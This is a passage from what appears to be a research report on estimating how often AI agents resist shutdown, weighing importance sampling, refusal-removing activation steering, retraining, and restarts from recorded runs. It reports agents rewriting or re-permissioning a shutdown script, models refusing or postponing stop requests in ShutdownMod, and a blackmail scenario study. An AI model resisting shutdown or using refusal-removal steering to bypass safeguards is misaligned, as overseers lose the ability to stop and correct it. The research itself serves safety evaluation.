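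The bound of 4ρ/n is almost useless for rare failures, though, because it covers every possible score at once and limits the absolute error. Using this bound to guarantee a typical error of 0.0001, half the rate in the example, requires 400 million runs even if the proposal is identical to the target.

### The cost of length

The weight is a product over tokens, so slight differences at each token compound. Agapiou and colleagues show this for the simplest case, in which the parts of a sample are independent and identically distributed. The average squared weight of the whole sample equals the average squared weight of one part, raised to the power of the number of parts.

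Chatterjee and Diaconis use a pair of coins, one fair and one that lands heads 70% of the time. If a researcher tosses the fair coin and reweights the results to learn about the biased one, ρ is 1.16 for one toss, 4.4 for ten, 2.8 million for a hundred and about 10⁶⁴ for a thousand. The variance overstates the difficulty somewhat. For a hundred tosses, the exponential of the KL divergence is only about 3,700, although the spread of the log weights could raise the required number of samples by a factor of about fifty. But both measures grow exponentially with the number of tosses.

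For language models it is convenient to think of a budget in nats. This time the KL divergence runs the other way and averages ln[q(x)/p(x)] over the proposal's runs. Yang and colleagues use it because it is the sum of the average divergences at each token, and both models' full distributions over the next token are available at every step. Their decomposition of this sum also gives the smallest budget that could work. To fail in half its runs when the target fails in 1 in 5,000, a proposal must spend at least

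0.5 × ln(0.5/0.0002) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9998) ≈ 3.6 nats

over the whole run. Anything beyond that distorts how the agent fails or how it behaves when it does not fail.

Suppose the developer alters the agent by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations at every token. Suppose also that the KL divergence between the steered and original agents averages 0.01 nats per token. This is a small change, roughly the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time. Over 50,000 tokens it adds up to 500 nats, about 140 times the minimum. The steered runs then have an average log weight of −500, so a typical weight is around 10⁻²¹⁷. With any feasible number of runs, the estimate would be zero for practical purposes, no matter how often the steered agent disabled the script.

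Over 400 tokens, the same steering adds up to 4 nats, just above the minimum. Whether that is good enough depends on which choices the steering changes. If the 4 nats are spread evenly over choices of wording unrelated to the script, ρ is roughly 2,700. A proposal that uses 3.6 nats in the ideal way has a ρ of about 2.

Agapiou and colleagues stress that a large number of dimensions does not by itself ruin importance sampling, and the same is true of a large number of tokens. Wherever the proposal is identical to the target model, each token contributes a factor of 1, so the extra length adds no variance to the weight. Angell and colleagues use this when they let a steered model write the beginning of a reply and the target model finish it. A late failure would require the reverse order, with the target model running for 40,000 tokens before the steering starts.

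But 400 tokens cover only four of the agent's steps, and in the running example the failure can happen at any of the last hundred steps. A proposal that steers only steps 401 to 404 produces many failures there and almost none later. In about 95% of batches of 500 runs, the developer would see only the early failures, and the estimate would be around 4% of the true rate. Choosing the four steps at random for each run would fix this by spreading the failures out, provided that q(x) averages over every possible choice. This works only for this particular gap, because the developer has to know in advance that failures may come at different times.

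No published experiment has used trajectories nearly this long. Yang and colleagues tested outputs of up to 50 tokens, a thousandth the length of the example run, and the events they looked for were mostly appearances of particular words.

### Two routes to the same failure

Failures can differ in method as well as timing. Suppose the agent can disable the shutdown script by route A, rewriting it so that it does nothing, or by route B, changing its permissions so that the operators cannot run it. The target model takes each route once in 10,000 runs, so the total failure rate is still 1 in 5,000. The proposal has learned route A very well but takes route B less often than the target does. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all failures by the same route have the same weight.

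| Route | Probability under the target model | Probability under the proposal | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrite the script | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| B: change its permissions | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10 |

The developer samples 500 runs. About 250 of them fail by route A, and together they contribute 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001 to the estimate. The chance that none of the 500 takes route B is

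(1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.995

so in about 99.5% of batches the estimate is close to 0.0001, half the true rate. In the remaining 0.5%, a single run by route B adds 10/500 = 0.02, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. Averaged over all batches, the two kinds of error cancel exactly and the result is 0.0002. The estimator is unbiased, and it is practically never right.

A developer with one batch would have no reason to be suspicious. The relative standard error, calculated the usual way, is about 4.5%, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.00009 to 0.00011, which excludes the true rate. But V is actually about 12,500 for this proposal, and a relative error of 10% would take 2.5 million runs, five times as many as direct counting needs. If the developer ran more batches and one of them came out 200 times higher than the rest, they might be tempted to discard it as a glitch, which would make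 the underestimate permanent.

The example also shows why Chatterjee and Diaconis's condition matters. The ratio of the target's conditional probability to the proposal's probability is 1 for route A and 50,000 for route B, so its logarithm is 0 for route A and 10.8 for route B. The log ratio averages 5.4 over the target's failures, but no failure has a log ratio near that average. By Beh and colleagues' condition, n has to be much larger than 50,000, because half of the target's failures have a ratio that high. Using the average alone would make 500 runs look sufficient, since exp(5.4) is only about 220.

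### Changing the weighting or the mixture

Some estimators divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

self-normalised estimate = [Σ w(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)] / [Σ w(xᵢ)]

Researchers need this form when they know the weights only up to an unknown constant, which cancels in the ratio. It can also reduce noise, because an error that multiplies all the weights by the same factor cancels too. But the estimate is biased, because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Agapiou and colleagues show that the bias is at most 12ρ/n. With ρ = 2 and 500 runs, this bound is 0.048, or 240 times the failure rate in the example. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for rare failures, though the actual bias may be far smaller.

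Dividing by the sum of the weights, or self-normalising, does not improve the estimate in the two-route example. Clean runs have a weight of about 2 and make up half of the batch, so the weights add up to about 500 and the estimate is still 0.0001. In long runs, self-normalising can make the estimate much worse. When one run outweighs all the others together, the estimate is close to 1 if that run failed and close to 0 if it did not. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with too few samples there is always some event that this estimator almost certainly gives a probability of 1, even though the event's true probability can be close to zero.

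Self-normalising also removes a useful check. If the proposal can produce everything the target can, the average weight over all its runs should be 1. An average of 10⁻²¹⁷ would show that something was badly wrong, but self-normalised weights always add up to 1. The check detects only large mismatches. In the two-route example, leaving out route B lowers the expected average weight by 0.0001, while the observed average varies by about 0.045 between batches by chance.

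Mixing in the target model gives stronger protection against large weights. For each run, the developer flips a fair coin and uses either the target model or the proposal from beginning to end. The mixture's probability for a run is then 0.5p(x) + 0.5q(x), whichever model produced it, so no weight can exceed 2. If the target model gets a share α of the runs, no weight exceeds 1/α, and matching the standard error of a direct count never takes more than 1/α times as many runs.

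With an equal mixture, the weight of route B in the example falls from 10 to about 1.8, and an estimate that includes one such run is about 19 times the true rate instead of 100 times. But route B still appears in only 2.7% of batches of 500 runs, and in the other batches the estimate is again half the true rate. The mixture limits how much an unseen route can increase the variance, but it does not help find that route. Sampling all 500 runs from the target model would find it in about 4.9% of batches.

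Angell and colleagues mix the two models at every token rather than once per run. This guarantees that the proposal can produce everything the target can, which keeps the KL divergence finite. But the guarantee helps very little in long runs. With an equal mix at each token, no single factor in the weight exceeds 2, but the product of 50,000 such factors could in principle reach 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰.

### Why a high effective sample size proves little

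The most common check on importance weights is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Agapiou and colleagues note that the effective sample size is n if all n weights are equal and 1 if one run has all the weight. For large n, it is close to n/ρ.

In the two-route example, a typical batch of 500 has an effective sample size of about 250 when the developer includes all the runs. This looks healthy, and would even with unlimited data, because ρ is almost exactly 2. The formula describes how well the proposal covers the target's behaviour as a whole, and 99.98% of that behaviour is clean runs, so a failure route could be almost entirely missing without visibly changing the effective sample size.

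Yang and colleagues restrict the formula to failures once these become common enough. This addresses the right question, but here the result is even more falsely reassuring. All 250 failures came by route A and have the same weight, so their effective sample size is 250, the maximum. With unlimited data, the ratio of effective to actual sample size would be 1 in 12,500. If a single failure by route B appeared in the sample, the effective sample size of the failures would drop from 250 to about 1. A low value is therefore a warning, but a high value shows only that the failures in the sample have similar weights. Yang and colleagues use the effective sample size to control how strongly they hold the proposal close to the target during training, but they treat it as rough feedback and say that it cannot certify coverage of failures nobody has observed.

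Other checks based on the same samples have the same weakness. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will probably fall below it, whatever the target and the proposal are. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, so this is more an objection in principle than a practical forecast. They suggest instead accepting the sample when the largest weight's average share of the total is below, say, 1%. In the two-route example the share is about 0.4%, so the batch passes. Chatterjee and Diaconis also give a counterexample with the same structure, in which half of the target's probability is on one point that the proposal rarely samples.

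A failure that did not come from the proposal can expose the missing route. If the developer has even one transcript of the target model changing the script's permissions, perhaps from an incident or an earlier direct count, they can score it under both models. Its weight of 10 is 50,000 times that of each failure in the batch, which shows that the proposal undersamples that way of failing. But the developer needs to have seen such a failure first, and if it occurs in 1 run in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 direct runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

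## Steered activations and retrained weights as sources of failures

Researchers have built proposal distributions for importance sampling by changing a language model's activations while it writes and by retraining its weights. Both have given good estimates for short texts, but nobody has published a test of either on an agent that resists shutdown.

### From rare inputs to rare outputs

In early work, the randomness came from the input rather than from the model's sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, drew strings of tokens at random and estimated how often small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models, would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. The transformers had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton used about 4 billion samples for each model and kind of input to measure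 the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then gave each estimation method roughly 65,000 model calls to estimate them.

Importance sampling searched for inputs more likely to produce the token, sampled more of those and reweighted the results. Activation extrapolation instead fitted a probability distribution to the model's activations or logits on ordinary inputs and calculated the chance of a value extreme enough to produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate on average. Both methods outperformed direct sampling, though the simplest version of extrapolation did so only barely.

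Extrapolation still has the advantage that it can estimate a behaviour's probability without finding an input that causes it. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, by Wu and Hilton at the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No feasible search will find an input that gives a chosen hash, so importance sampling returns zero, but treating the output as random immediately gives the right probability. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that single-token outputs are unrealistic, since a filter could block them. They are worried about behaviour that involves long chains of generated text or interaction with the outside world.

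Yang and colleagues report that a later group made the search over inputs more efficient. Other researchers, including Yang's group, keep the prompt fixed instead of varying it, so whether the event occurs depends on the randomness in the model's sampling. This is closer to the case of an agent that does the same task 5,000 times and disables its shutdown script once.

### Steering a model away from refusal

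Angell and colleagues weakened refusal in models that refuse harmful requests. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and recorded its activations just before the reply began. For each of many layers and token positions, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Each difference is a direction along which the model's activations differ between the two kinds of request.

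They then picked one direction using 32 further requests of each kind. Removing the chosen direction had to make the model answer harmful requests while hardly changing its outputs on harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. The proposal is the model with part of this direction removed at every token and layer. If h is an activation and r the direction, scaled to length 1, the steered activation is

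h − λ(r · h)r

where λ runs from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which removes the direction completely. Building this proposal takes harmful *requests* but no harmful answers.

Two adjustments keep the proposal close to the target model. The first, described earlier, mixes the steered and original models at every token. The second switches from the steered model to the original after the first few tokens of the reply, after which the importance weight stops changing.

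Switching from the steered model to the original works well for refusals because an answer's opening words often determine whether the model refuses. Angell and colleagues print two answers from Llama-3.1-8B to a request for help with a fake passport, a refusal that begins "I can't provide" and a harmful answer that begins "I can provide". Once the steered model has written "I can provide", the original model may well go on to give the harmful answer.

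That leaves three settings to choose: the strength of the steering, the share of the original model in the mixture, and the token at which to switch. Angell and colleagues generated pilot answers using many random combinations of settings, had a judge score them, and computed for each candidate combination

score = average of [w(x) × f(x) × ln q(x)]

Here w(x) and f(x) are the importance weight and the yes-or-no score, as before, and q(x) is the answer's probability under the candidate settings. The best candidate makes the harmful answers most probable, with each answer counted in proportion to its weight. This cross-entropy criterion is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the target model's failures from the proposal, the quantity in Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule. It takes little compute, because the existing pilot answers can be scored under each candidate without generating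 new ones.

But only harmful answers that turn up in the pilot count toward the score. If the steered models never fail in a certain way in the pilot, the criterion does not favor settings that would cover that kind of failure.

### How the weighted estimates compared with direct counts

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the five small models and 313 requests from their direct counts, with the requests taken from StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful prompts. They chose the settings for each model on a tenth of the requests. They then drew 1,000 answers per request from the resulting proposal and compared the estimates with counts from 10,000 direct samples. Most of the estimates were close to the direct counts. They report a 10- to 20-fold saving over direct sampling and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

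The direct counts are too noisy to confirm that last figure for individual requests. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with a count of zero from the comparison. At 1 in 5,000, the expected count is two. At 1 in 1,000, the expected count is ten, and a count of ten has a 95% interval from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 550. So the agreement is reasonably good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, and weaker evidence for the rate in the running example.

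Below that, the estimates are unchecked. For one request to Phi-4, the weighted estimate was 5 in a trillion. The true probability might be that low, or the steered model might have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed the ones Phi-4 occasionally writes.

Reweighting also doesn't correct the judge's errors, because importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the target model's outputs, not how often they contain failures. In the earlier example with two routes to the same failure, a run without a failure had a weight of about 2. Wrongly flagging one such run in a batch of 500 would add 0.004 to the estimate, 20 times the true failure rate.

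A second experiment, on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), is closer to corrigibility because nobody asked for the bad behaviour. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B 20 innocent but leading questions per trait, such as one about the mating habits of an octopus that lives in trees. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored each answer for the trait and for coherence, and an answer had to score at least 50 out of 100 on both to count. The coherence requirement matters because strong steering can turn a model's text into nonsense.

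Weighted sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two traits. Here too, the choice of questions made the test easier. Angell and colleagues say an ordinary question has a negligible chance of producing either trait, so they needed questions that produced the traits often enough for direct sampling to supply a reference.

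If a 10- to 20-fold reduction in runs carried over to the agent that disables its script once in 5,000 runs, estimating that rate to within 10% would take 25,000 to 50,000 runs instead of 500,000. That would still be more than most developers could afford for one task.

### Retraining a model to produce the event

Yang and colleagues retrain the model's weights instead, in a method they call Iterative Unalignment. They use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. They use a rank of 16, so for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, training adjusts 32,000 numbers rather than a million.

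Training needs a signal before the first failure occurs. Suppose the event is that the word "connect" appears somewhere in the output. Almost every output scores 0, so the scores don't show which changes to the model would make the event more likely. But the model computes a probability for "connect" at every position, even where it samples a different word. Yang and colleagues average the logarithm of this probability over the output and train the model to increase that average. Such a score is called a surrogate because it stands in for the event during training. The final estimate still uses the exact yes-or-no definition of the event.

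If the training did nothing else, the model would soon write "connect" everywhere, and its outputs would look nothing like the rare outputs in which the original model uses the word. The full training objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

objective = average of [surrogate − λ × divergence from the original model]

Yang and colleagues compute this KL divergence, called reverse KL, token by token on the proposal's own outputs. As the event becomes common in these outputs, the penalty starts to measure how much the proposal distorts the relative probabilities of different versions of the event. They also tried computing the divergence on the original model's outputs, but those almost never contain the event, and the penalty failed to stop the proposal from concentrating on a few versions of it.

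The right strength for the penalty, λ, changes during training. If the penalty is too weak, the proposal collapses onto a few outputs, and if it is too strong, the event stays rare. After each batch, the training program raises λ if the effective sample size is below a target, which means the weights are too uneven, and lowers λ if it is above the target. At first the target is 0.5% of the batch. Once at least a tenth of the outputs contain the event, the target becomes 10% of those outputs. In the earlier variance formula, 10% corresponds to V = 9, so the weights may still be quite uneven when training meets its target.

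For the single-word events, training took 300 rounds of 128 outputs each. Yang and colleagues then froze the proposal and drew new outputs for the estimate.

### Results on texts of up to 50 tokens

The tests covered 319 combinations of event, model and output length. The models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion. Each wrote the start of a story, which was 10, 30 or 50 tokens long for GPT-2 and 10 for Gemma-2. The event was the appearance of one particular token in 246 combinations, a simple classifier rating the text as profane in 63, and the appearance of three particular tokens in the other ten.

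Yang and colleagues chose single tokens because the model's own probabilities give precise reference rates for them, down to about 1 in a billion. For five such events, with rates from 6 in 10,000 to 1 in 70 million, the trained proposals produced the event in 17% to 62% of outputs. The estimates for these events were within 36% of the reference rates.

Yang and colleagues compared the methods by counting the samples each needed for 95% of its estimates to land within a factor of ten of the reference rate. For 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the trained proposals needed about 1,100 samples, while direct sampling needed about 92 million. With the compute used for training included, the trained proposals reduced total compute for events this rare by an average factor of more than 800 at all three output lengths.

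Much of this saving arises because direct sampling does so badly on such rare events. To get within a factor of ten of the true rate, direct sampling mainly has to produce the event at least once, and by the rule of three the number of samples this takes is about 3 divided by the rate. The amount of training needed stays the same however rare the event is. The saving is much smaller at more moderate rates, as it was for the events with three required words.

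| Words required in ten tokens | Rate | Direct samples | Weighted samples | Compute saving, with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, the, king (any order) | 1 in 5,050 | 15,118 | 384 | 0.23 times |
| the, was, people (in this order) | 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 times |
| the, was, connect (any order) | 1 in 270,000 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| the, was, connect (in this order) | 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times |

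The last two rows show the largest reductions in compute for any event with several words. The first row has almost exactly the failure rate of the running example, and there Iterative Unalignment used more than four times as much compute as direct sampling. After training, however, it needed far fewer samples, so it would compare better if a developer wanted a more precise estimate, for which direct sampling needs much more compute.

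Events that require three words in any order were harder because the words can appear in six orders and the proposal has to cover all of them. In one sampled output, GPT-2 satisfied a condition of this kind with "Once upon a time, the village was fooling itself." Disabling a shutdown script is probably more like these events than like the appearance of a single word, because the agent has to find the script, decide to act on it and run a suitable command, and it can do these things in many ways.

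Yang and colleagues also used their training objective to fit a single steering vector, which they added at every layer and token. On 50-token outputs, this vector gave smaller savings than the retrained weights, and its advantage shrank faster as they required more accuracy. This result does not show that retraining works better than Angell's method, which steers differently and can switch the steering off partway. Yang and colleagues did not run that method because it needs examples of failures, which are scarce at the rates they studied.

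### Where example failures would come from

That objection applies only partly to harmful requests, since Angell and colleagues found the refusal direction without using any harmful answers, though they needed some to tune the settings. It applies more directly to corrigibility. An agent that disables its shutdown script late in a run has usually not received a request that would prompt a refusal, so there may be no refusal to remove.

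In the sycophancy experiment, Angell and colleagues built the steering vector another way. They gave the model one system prompt that encouraged sycophancy and another that asked only for helpfulness. They kept the answers that a judge confirmed as sycophantic or non-sycophantic, averaged the activations over each set and used the difference as the steering vector. A developer could do the same with a system prompt that tells the agent to keep itself running at all costs. This would produce many failures, but the agent would be following its instructions when it failed.

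Existing tests can also supply a steering direction. In ShutdownMod, Qwen 3.8 27B often failed to comply when the stop request had no trusted operator or signature check behind it. Because the model's weights are public, anyone could record its activations in runs where it complied and runs where it did not, then derive a direction from the difference. That direction might mostly capture doubt about whether the request was genuine.

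Failures produced by steering or retraining may have different causes from those in ordinary long runs. Suppose some late failures happen because compaction has removed the rule that protects the script, and the agent then edits the script as it would any other file in its way. Steering along a direction that represents deliberate resistance would make deliberate sabotage common but leave these careless edits as rare as before. The estimate would then miss the careless failures in nearly every batch, just as the proposal in the earlier example missed route B.

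A developer could look for this problem by building several proposals from different sources and comparing them. If a proposal based on instructed resistance and one based on disputed authority gave similar estimates and a similar mix of failures, that would be modest evidence of good coverage. If they disagreed, the higher estimate would usually deserve more weight, because poor coverage makes most estimates too low. (An estimate that depends on one run with a huge weight is an exception.)

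Angell and colleagues computed the refusal direction from single requests, at the tokens just before the reply. The same vector may have a weaker or different effect 40,000 tokens into a run, when the context is full of tool outputs, earlier plans and perhaps summaries. A developer could test this fairly easily by steering an agent at the end of recorded runs and checking whether it still attempts to disable the script, and how.

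### A surrogate for disabling the script

Iterative Unalignment does not need example failures, but a developer must supply a surrogate. Yang and colleagues argue that a surrogate can safely be too broad but not too narrow. If it also favours harmless outputs, applying the exact definition of the event later removes them, though some samples are wasted. If it leaves out some kinds of failure, training may make those kinds even rarer, and the penalty cannot undo this.

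They illustrate this with an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. A smooth score for the whole sequence would be hard to write, but every version of the sequence includes the delete command. Training could therefore make that command more likely, and the exact definition of the failure could then be used to discard attempts in which the agent lacked the permissions.

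The same idea works less well for the shutdown script, because rewriting the script (route A) and changing its permissions (route B) use different commands. A surrogate that scored only write commands would train the proposal on route A and miss route B. Both routes normally include the script's file path, but a surrogate based on the probability of writing that path would also favour runs in which the agent only reads the script or lists its directory. It would still miss an agent that changes the permissions of the whole directory or kills the process that would have run the script.

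An agent that ignores a stop order may be easier to cover. The failure is that the agent doesn't stop, so the surrogate could be the probability that its next action is anything other than stopping. This includes every way of carrying on without the developer having to list them. The judge would still have to separate resistance from reasonable last steps such as saving a file.

Only a small experiment shows how a mismatched surrogate affects the estimate. Yang and colleagues trained one proposal to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probabilities of five events. The error was lowest when the event was simply that "connect" appeared, and it grew when other words also counted or when additional words were required. Yang and colleagues call the result preliminary, and all five events were combinations of words in short texts.

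Long runs may cause a further problem that is hard to see in short texts. During each update, Iterative Unalignment treats the sampled output as fixed and adjusts only the probabilities at the positions the model visited. If an agent writes a line of reasoning that makes it likely to disable the script 200 tokens later, the surrogate gives that line no direct credit. It only raises the probability of the file path at whatever position the agent has reached. The proposal might therefore learn to name the script abruptly, in the middle of unrelated work, while the original agent's rare failures follow from a chain of reasoning. The penalty discourages abrupt failures because they are so unlikely under the original model, but training still has to find the more natural ones. Events that consist of one odd word are a poor test of this problem because they need no preparation.

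### Access to the model

Both methods require the model's weights, because Angell and colleagues have to read and change activations and Yang and colleagues have to compute gradients. Outside researchers could therefore apply the methods to Qwen 3.8 27B, but for Anthropic's Fable 5 they would need the company to run the experiment or give them access. A developer can use either method on its own models, though Iterative Unalignment has so far been tried only on models far smaller than those now run as agents.

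A developer could use a prompt instead of steering. Angell and colleagues mention prompting as another way to make an unsafe proposal. They also suggest future work on methods that need only the output probabilities and the ability to supply the beginning of a reply. The developer would add an instruction that encourages the failure, sample runs, and compute the probability of the same tokens without the instruction. But the instruction could leave traces throughout the run. For example, the agent might keep referring to it in its reasoning, and the original agent would almost never write those passages.

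Any of these proposals, if successful, would produce an agent that disables its shutdown script in perhaps half of its runs. The developer would have to run the agent in a sandbox, with a separate way to stop it that the agent could not reach.

### From 50 tokens to 50,000

Run length is probably the largest obstacle to using either method on agents. A fixed steering vector acts on every token, whether or not the script is relevant, so even a weak vector can use up far too many nats over a long run.

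Retrained weights could in principle do better, because their effect depends on the context. A proposal might behave like the original agent through hours of ordinary programming and differ only when the shutdown script appeared. Training with the penalty encourages this, since every unnecessary change adds to the penalty. Yang and colleagues found that the savings persisted as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, which is encouraging but covers only a fivefold increase. To stay within the same total budget over 50,000 tokens, the average change per token would have to be a thousand times smaller than at 50 tokens.

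Training would also take a lot of compute. At 300 rounds of 128 runs, the agent would complete 38,400 runs and generate 1.9 billion tokens before the estimate began. The same number of direct runs would contain about eight failures on average and give a relative error of about 36%, without a surrogate or concerns about coverage. Direct counting would therefore be better for a rough estimate.

Retraining might still require fewer runs for a precise estimate. If the trained agent failed in half its runs and its weights met the target of V = 9, another 1,900 runs would bring the relative error down to 10%. The total would be about 40,000 runs instead of 500,000. This assumes that training works as well on agents as on ten-token stories and takes no more rounds, which nobody has tested.

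Using the retrained weights only after step 400 would leave fewer tokens to control, but the original agent would still have to write the first 400 steps of every run, both in training and for the estimate.

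## Restarting from recorded, written and steered prefixes

In the running example, the agent writes 40,000 tokens before anything can go wrong. A developer can avoid regenerating them by recording a run up to step 400 and continuing it many times from there. The recorded part is called a prefix. If failure were equally likely after every prefix, one prefix would be enough, and each continuation would take 10,000 tokens instead of the 50,000 in a full run. Saving more tokens than that requires prefixes after which failure is unusually likely. The target model seldom reaches such prefixes, so the estimate has to account for their rarity.

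### Conditional and overall rates

Continuing one prefix many times measures the chance of failure given that prefix. The rate for whole runs also depends on how often the target model reaches it:

rate of failure after the cut = sum over all prefixes of P(prefix) × P(failure | prefix)

The second factor can vary widely between prefixes. *VERS* (2026), a paper on steering reasoning models, cut 200 correct reasoning traces at two kinds of paragraph break and had the model write 60 more tokens. The next paragraph opened with an expression of doubt in 8.8% of continuations from ordinary breaks and 96.5% of continuations from breaks where the original trace had gone on with "Wait". The share of all paragraphs that open with doubt also depends on how common each kind of break is. The 96.5% figure is high partly because the experimenters chose those breaks by what the model had originally written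 next. A developer who restarted only from runs that had ended in failure would inflate the conditional rate in the same way.

How the developer obtains the prefixes determines whether P(prefix) is known. Prefixes recorded from randomly chosen runs of the target model appear as often as they do in ordinary use. If an evaluator wrote a prefix or took it from another model, there is no way to tell from the prefix how often the target model would reach it. A steered model reaches risky prefixes more often than it would unsteered, but importance weights can correct for this.

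### Forty warning signs in 2,000 runs

Suppose a developer runs the target model 2,000 times up to step 400 and looks for a warning sign, such as the agent having opened the shutdown script and noted that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished. The sign appears in 40 runs. The developer continues each of these 250 times, and 100 of the 10,000 continuations contain a failure:

failure rate ≈ (40/2,000) × (100/10,000) = 2% × 1% = 0.0002

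This is the same 1 in 5,000 as before. The natural runs take 80 million tokens and the continuations take 100 million. Those 180 million tokens would be enough for 3,600 complete runs, which would contain less than one failure on average.

It is tempting to treat the continuations as 10,000 independent runs, in which case 100 failures would give a relative error of 10%. But they all start from 40 histories. Another 2,000 runs might have produced 30 or 50 histories with the sign, and some might have been much more dangerous. Let U be the unevenness of the failure rates among the prefixes, meaning their variance divided by the square of their mean. Then

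(relative standard error)² ≈ (1/40) × (1 + U + 100/250)

The 1 comes from chance in how many runs show the sign, and U comes from differences between those runs. The last term comes from chance in the continuations. Its 100 is one divided by the conditional failure rate, and its 250 is the number of continuations per prefix. More continuations shrink only this last term, and the rest depends on the number of prefixes.

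If all 40 prefixes are equally risky, U is zero and the relative error is about 19%. Unlimited continuations would reduce it only to 16%. If 4 of the 40 lead to failure 10% of the time and the others never do, U is 9 and the relative error is 51%, which unlimited continuations would reduce to 50%. To match this precision, direct counting would need about 40 times as many tokens in the first case and about 5 times as many in the second.

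In a worse case, 1 in every 100 prefixes with the sign always leads to failure and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 1 in 5,000, but there is about a two in three chance that none of the 40 prefixes is one that leads to failure. All 10,000 continuations would then be free of failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.03% on a conditional rate that is really 1%.

A developer can get an interval that better reflects the uncertainty by resampling whole prefixes, each with all its continuations. The failure counts for each prefix also help the developer decide how to divide the tokens. If a few prefixes account for most failures, it is better to use more of the tokens for natural runs. For the same 180 million tokens, the developer could make 4,000 natural runs and continue each of about 80 prefixes 25 times, which reduces the error in the uneven case from 51% to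 about 41%. In the even case, this split would be worse than the original one.

The estimate also leaves out failures in the 1,960 runs without the sign. If those runs also fail at a rate of 1 in 5,000, the true overall rate is about twice the estimate. Finishing each of them once would take only another 20 million tokens, but at that failure rate the developer would see no failures about two times in three, and the resulting upper bound of 0.15% would be more than seven times the estimate. Showing that these runs add less than a tenth to the estimate would take about 150,000 continuations with no failures, or 1.5 billion tokens. Without that evidence, 1 in 5,000 is better read as the rate of failures that follow the sign.

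A good sign therefore has to come before nearly all failures, and it is hard to know in advance which signs do. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models could blackmail someone. For each model, they took 20 reasoning traces that had ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences declaring that the model's survival came first had almost no effect on the outcome, while sentences that set out a plan had more. A warning sign only has to predict failure, not cause it, but this result is some reason to look for plans rather than statements about survival. The developer should also choose the sign before looking at any continuations, or confirm it on fresh runs, because the sign that performs best among many candidates will have done so partly by luck.

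### Shutdown requests inserted into recorded runs

ShutdownMod uses restarts to test corrigibility directly, by inserting a shutdown request into a recorded run. Biyani and colleagues wrote six versions of the request: a direct order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that needed the agent's resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancellation of the task, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget.

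The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's signature. After a check, it still had to decide how to respond. Postponing, refusing and proposing another command for the task all counted as non-compliance. The harness recorded proposed commands without running them, and they made up most of the non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks. The seven models were Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K3, Grok 4.6, Qwen 3.8 27B and GPT-5.6 Sol. With three sets of 50 tasks or sessions, six requests and ten positions, the design called for 63,000 trials across the seven models.

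Pooled over models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the recorded developer sessions. The effect of the request's wording differed between the three sets. The budget warning produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, where some agents took it as a reason to hurry. Scheduled shutdowns and production incidents produced the most on Terminal-Bench, and direct orders produced the most in the developer sessions. Requests that cancelled the task produced the least in all three sets.

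The scoring rule also matters more for some models than others. DeepSeek's non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 8.5%, but in another 20% of responses it neither stopped nor was counted as non-compliant, for instance because the response was empty or malformed. An operator who counts every failure to stop would put the rate at 28.5%.

The pooled results by position, described earlier, hide opposite trends in individual models. The table gives non-compliance on Terminal-Bench at three points in the recorded run, with and without the trusted operator and signature check.

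| Model and condition | First tenth | Just past the middle | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B, with check | 21.6% | 11.5% | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with check | 1.0% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| Kimi K3, with check | 4.4% | 6.6% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, without check | 35.5% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, without check | 3.2% | 3.6% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K3, without check | 19.4% | 25.9% | 30.0% |

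Qwen's rate rose without the check but fell with it, largely because Qwen described the request as suspicious less often at later positions. Each figure without the check comes from only about 30 responses, so the individual values are rough, but the pooled rate on SWE-bench without the check also rose, from 2.3% in the first tenth to 10.0% in the last. Whether resistance to shutdown grows late in a run seems to depend on the model and on how the request arrives, so a developer can't assume that it will rise or fall.

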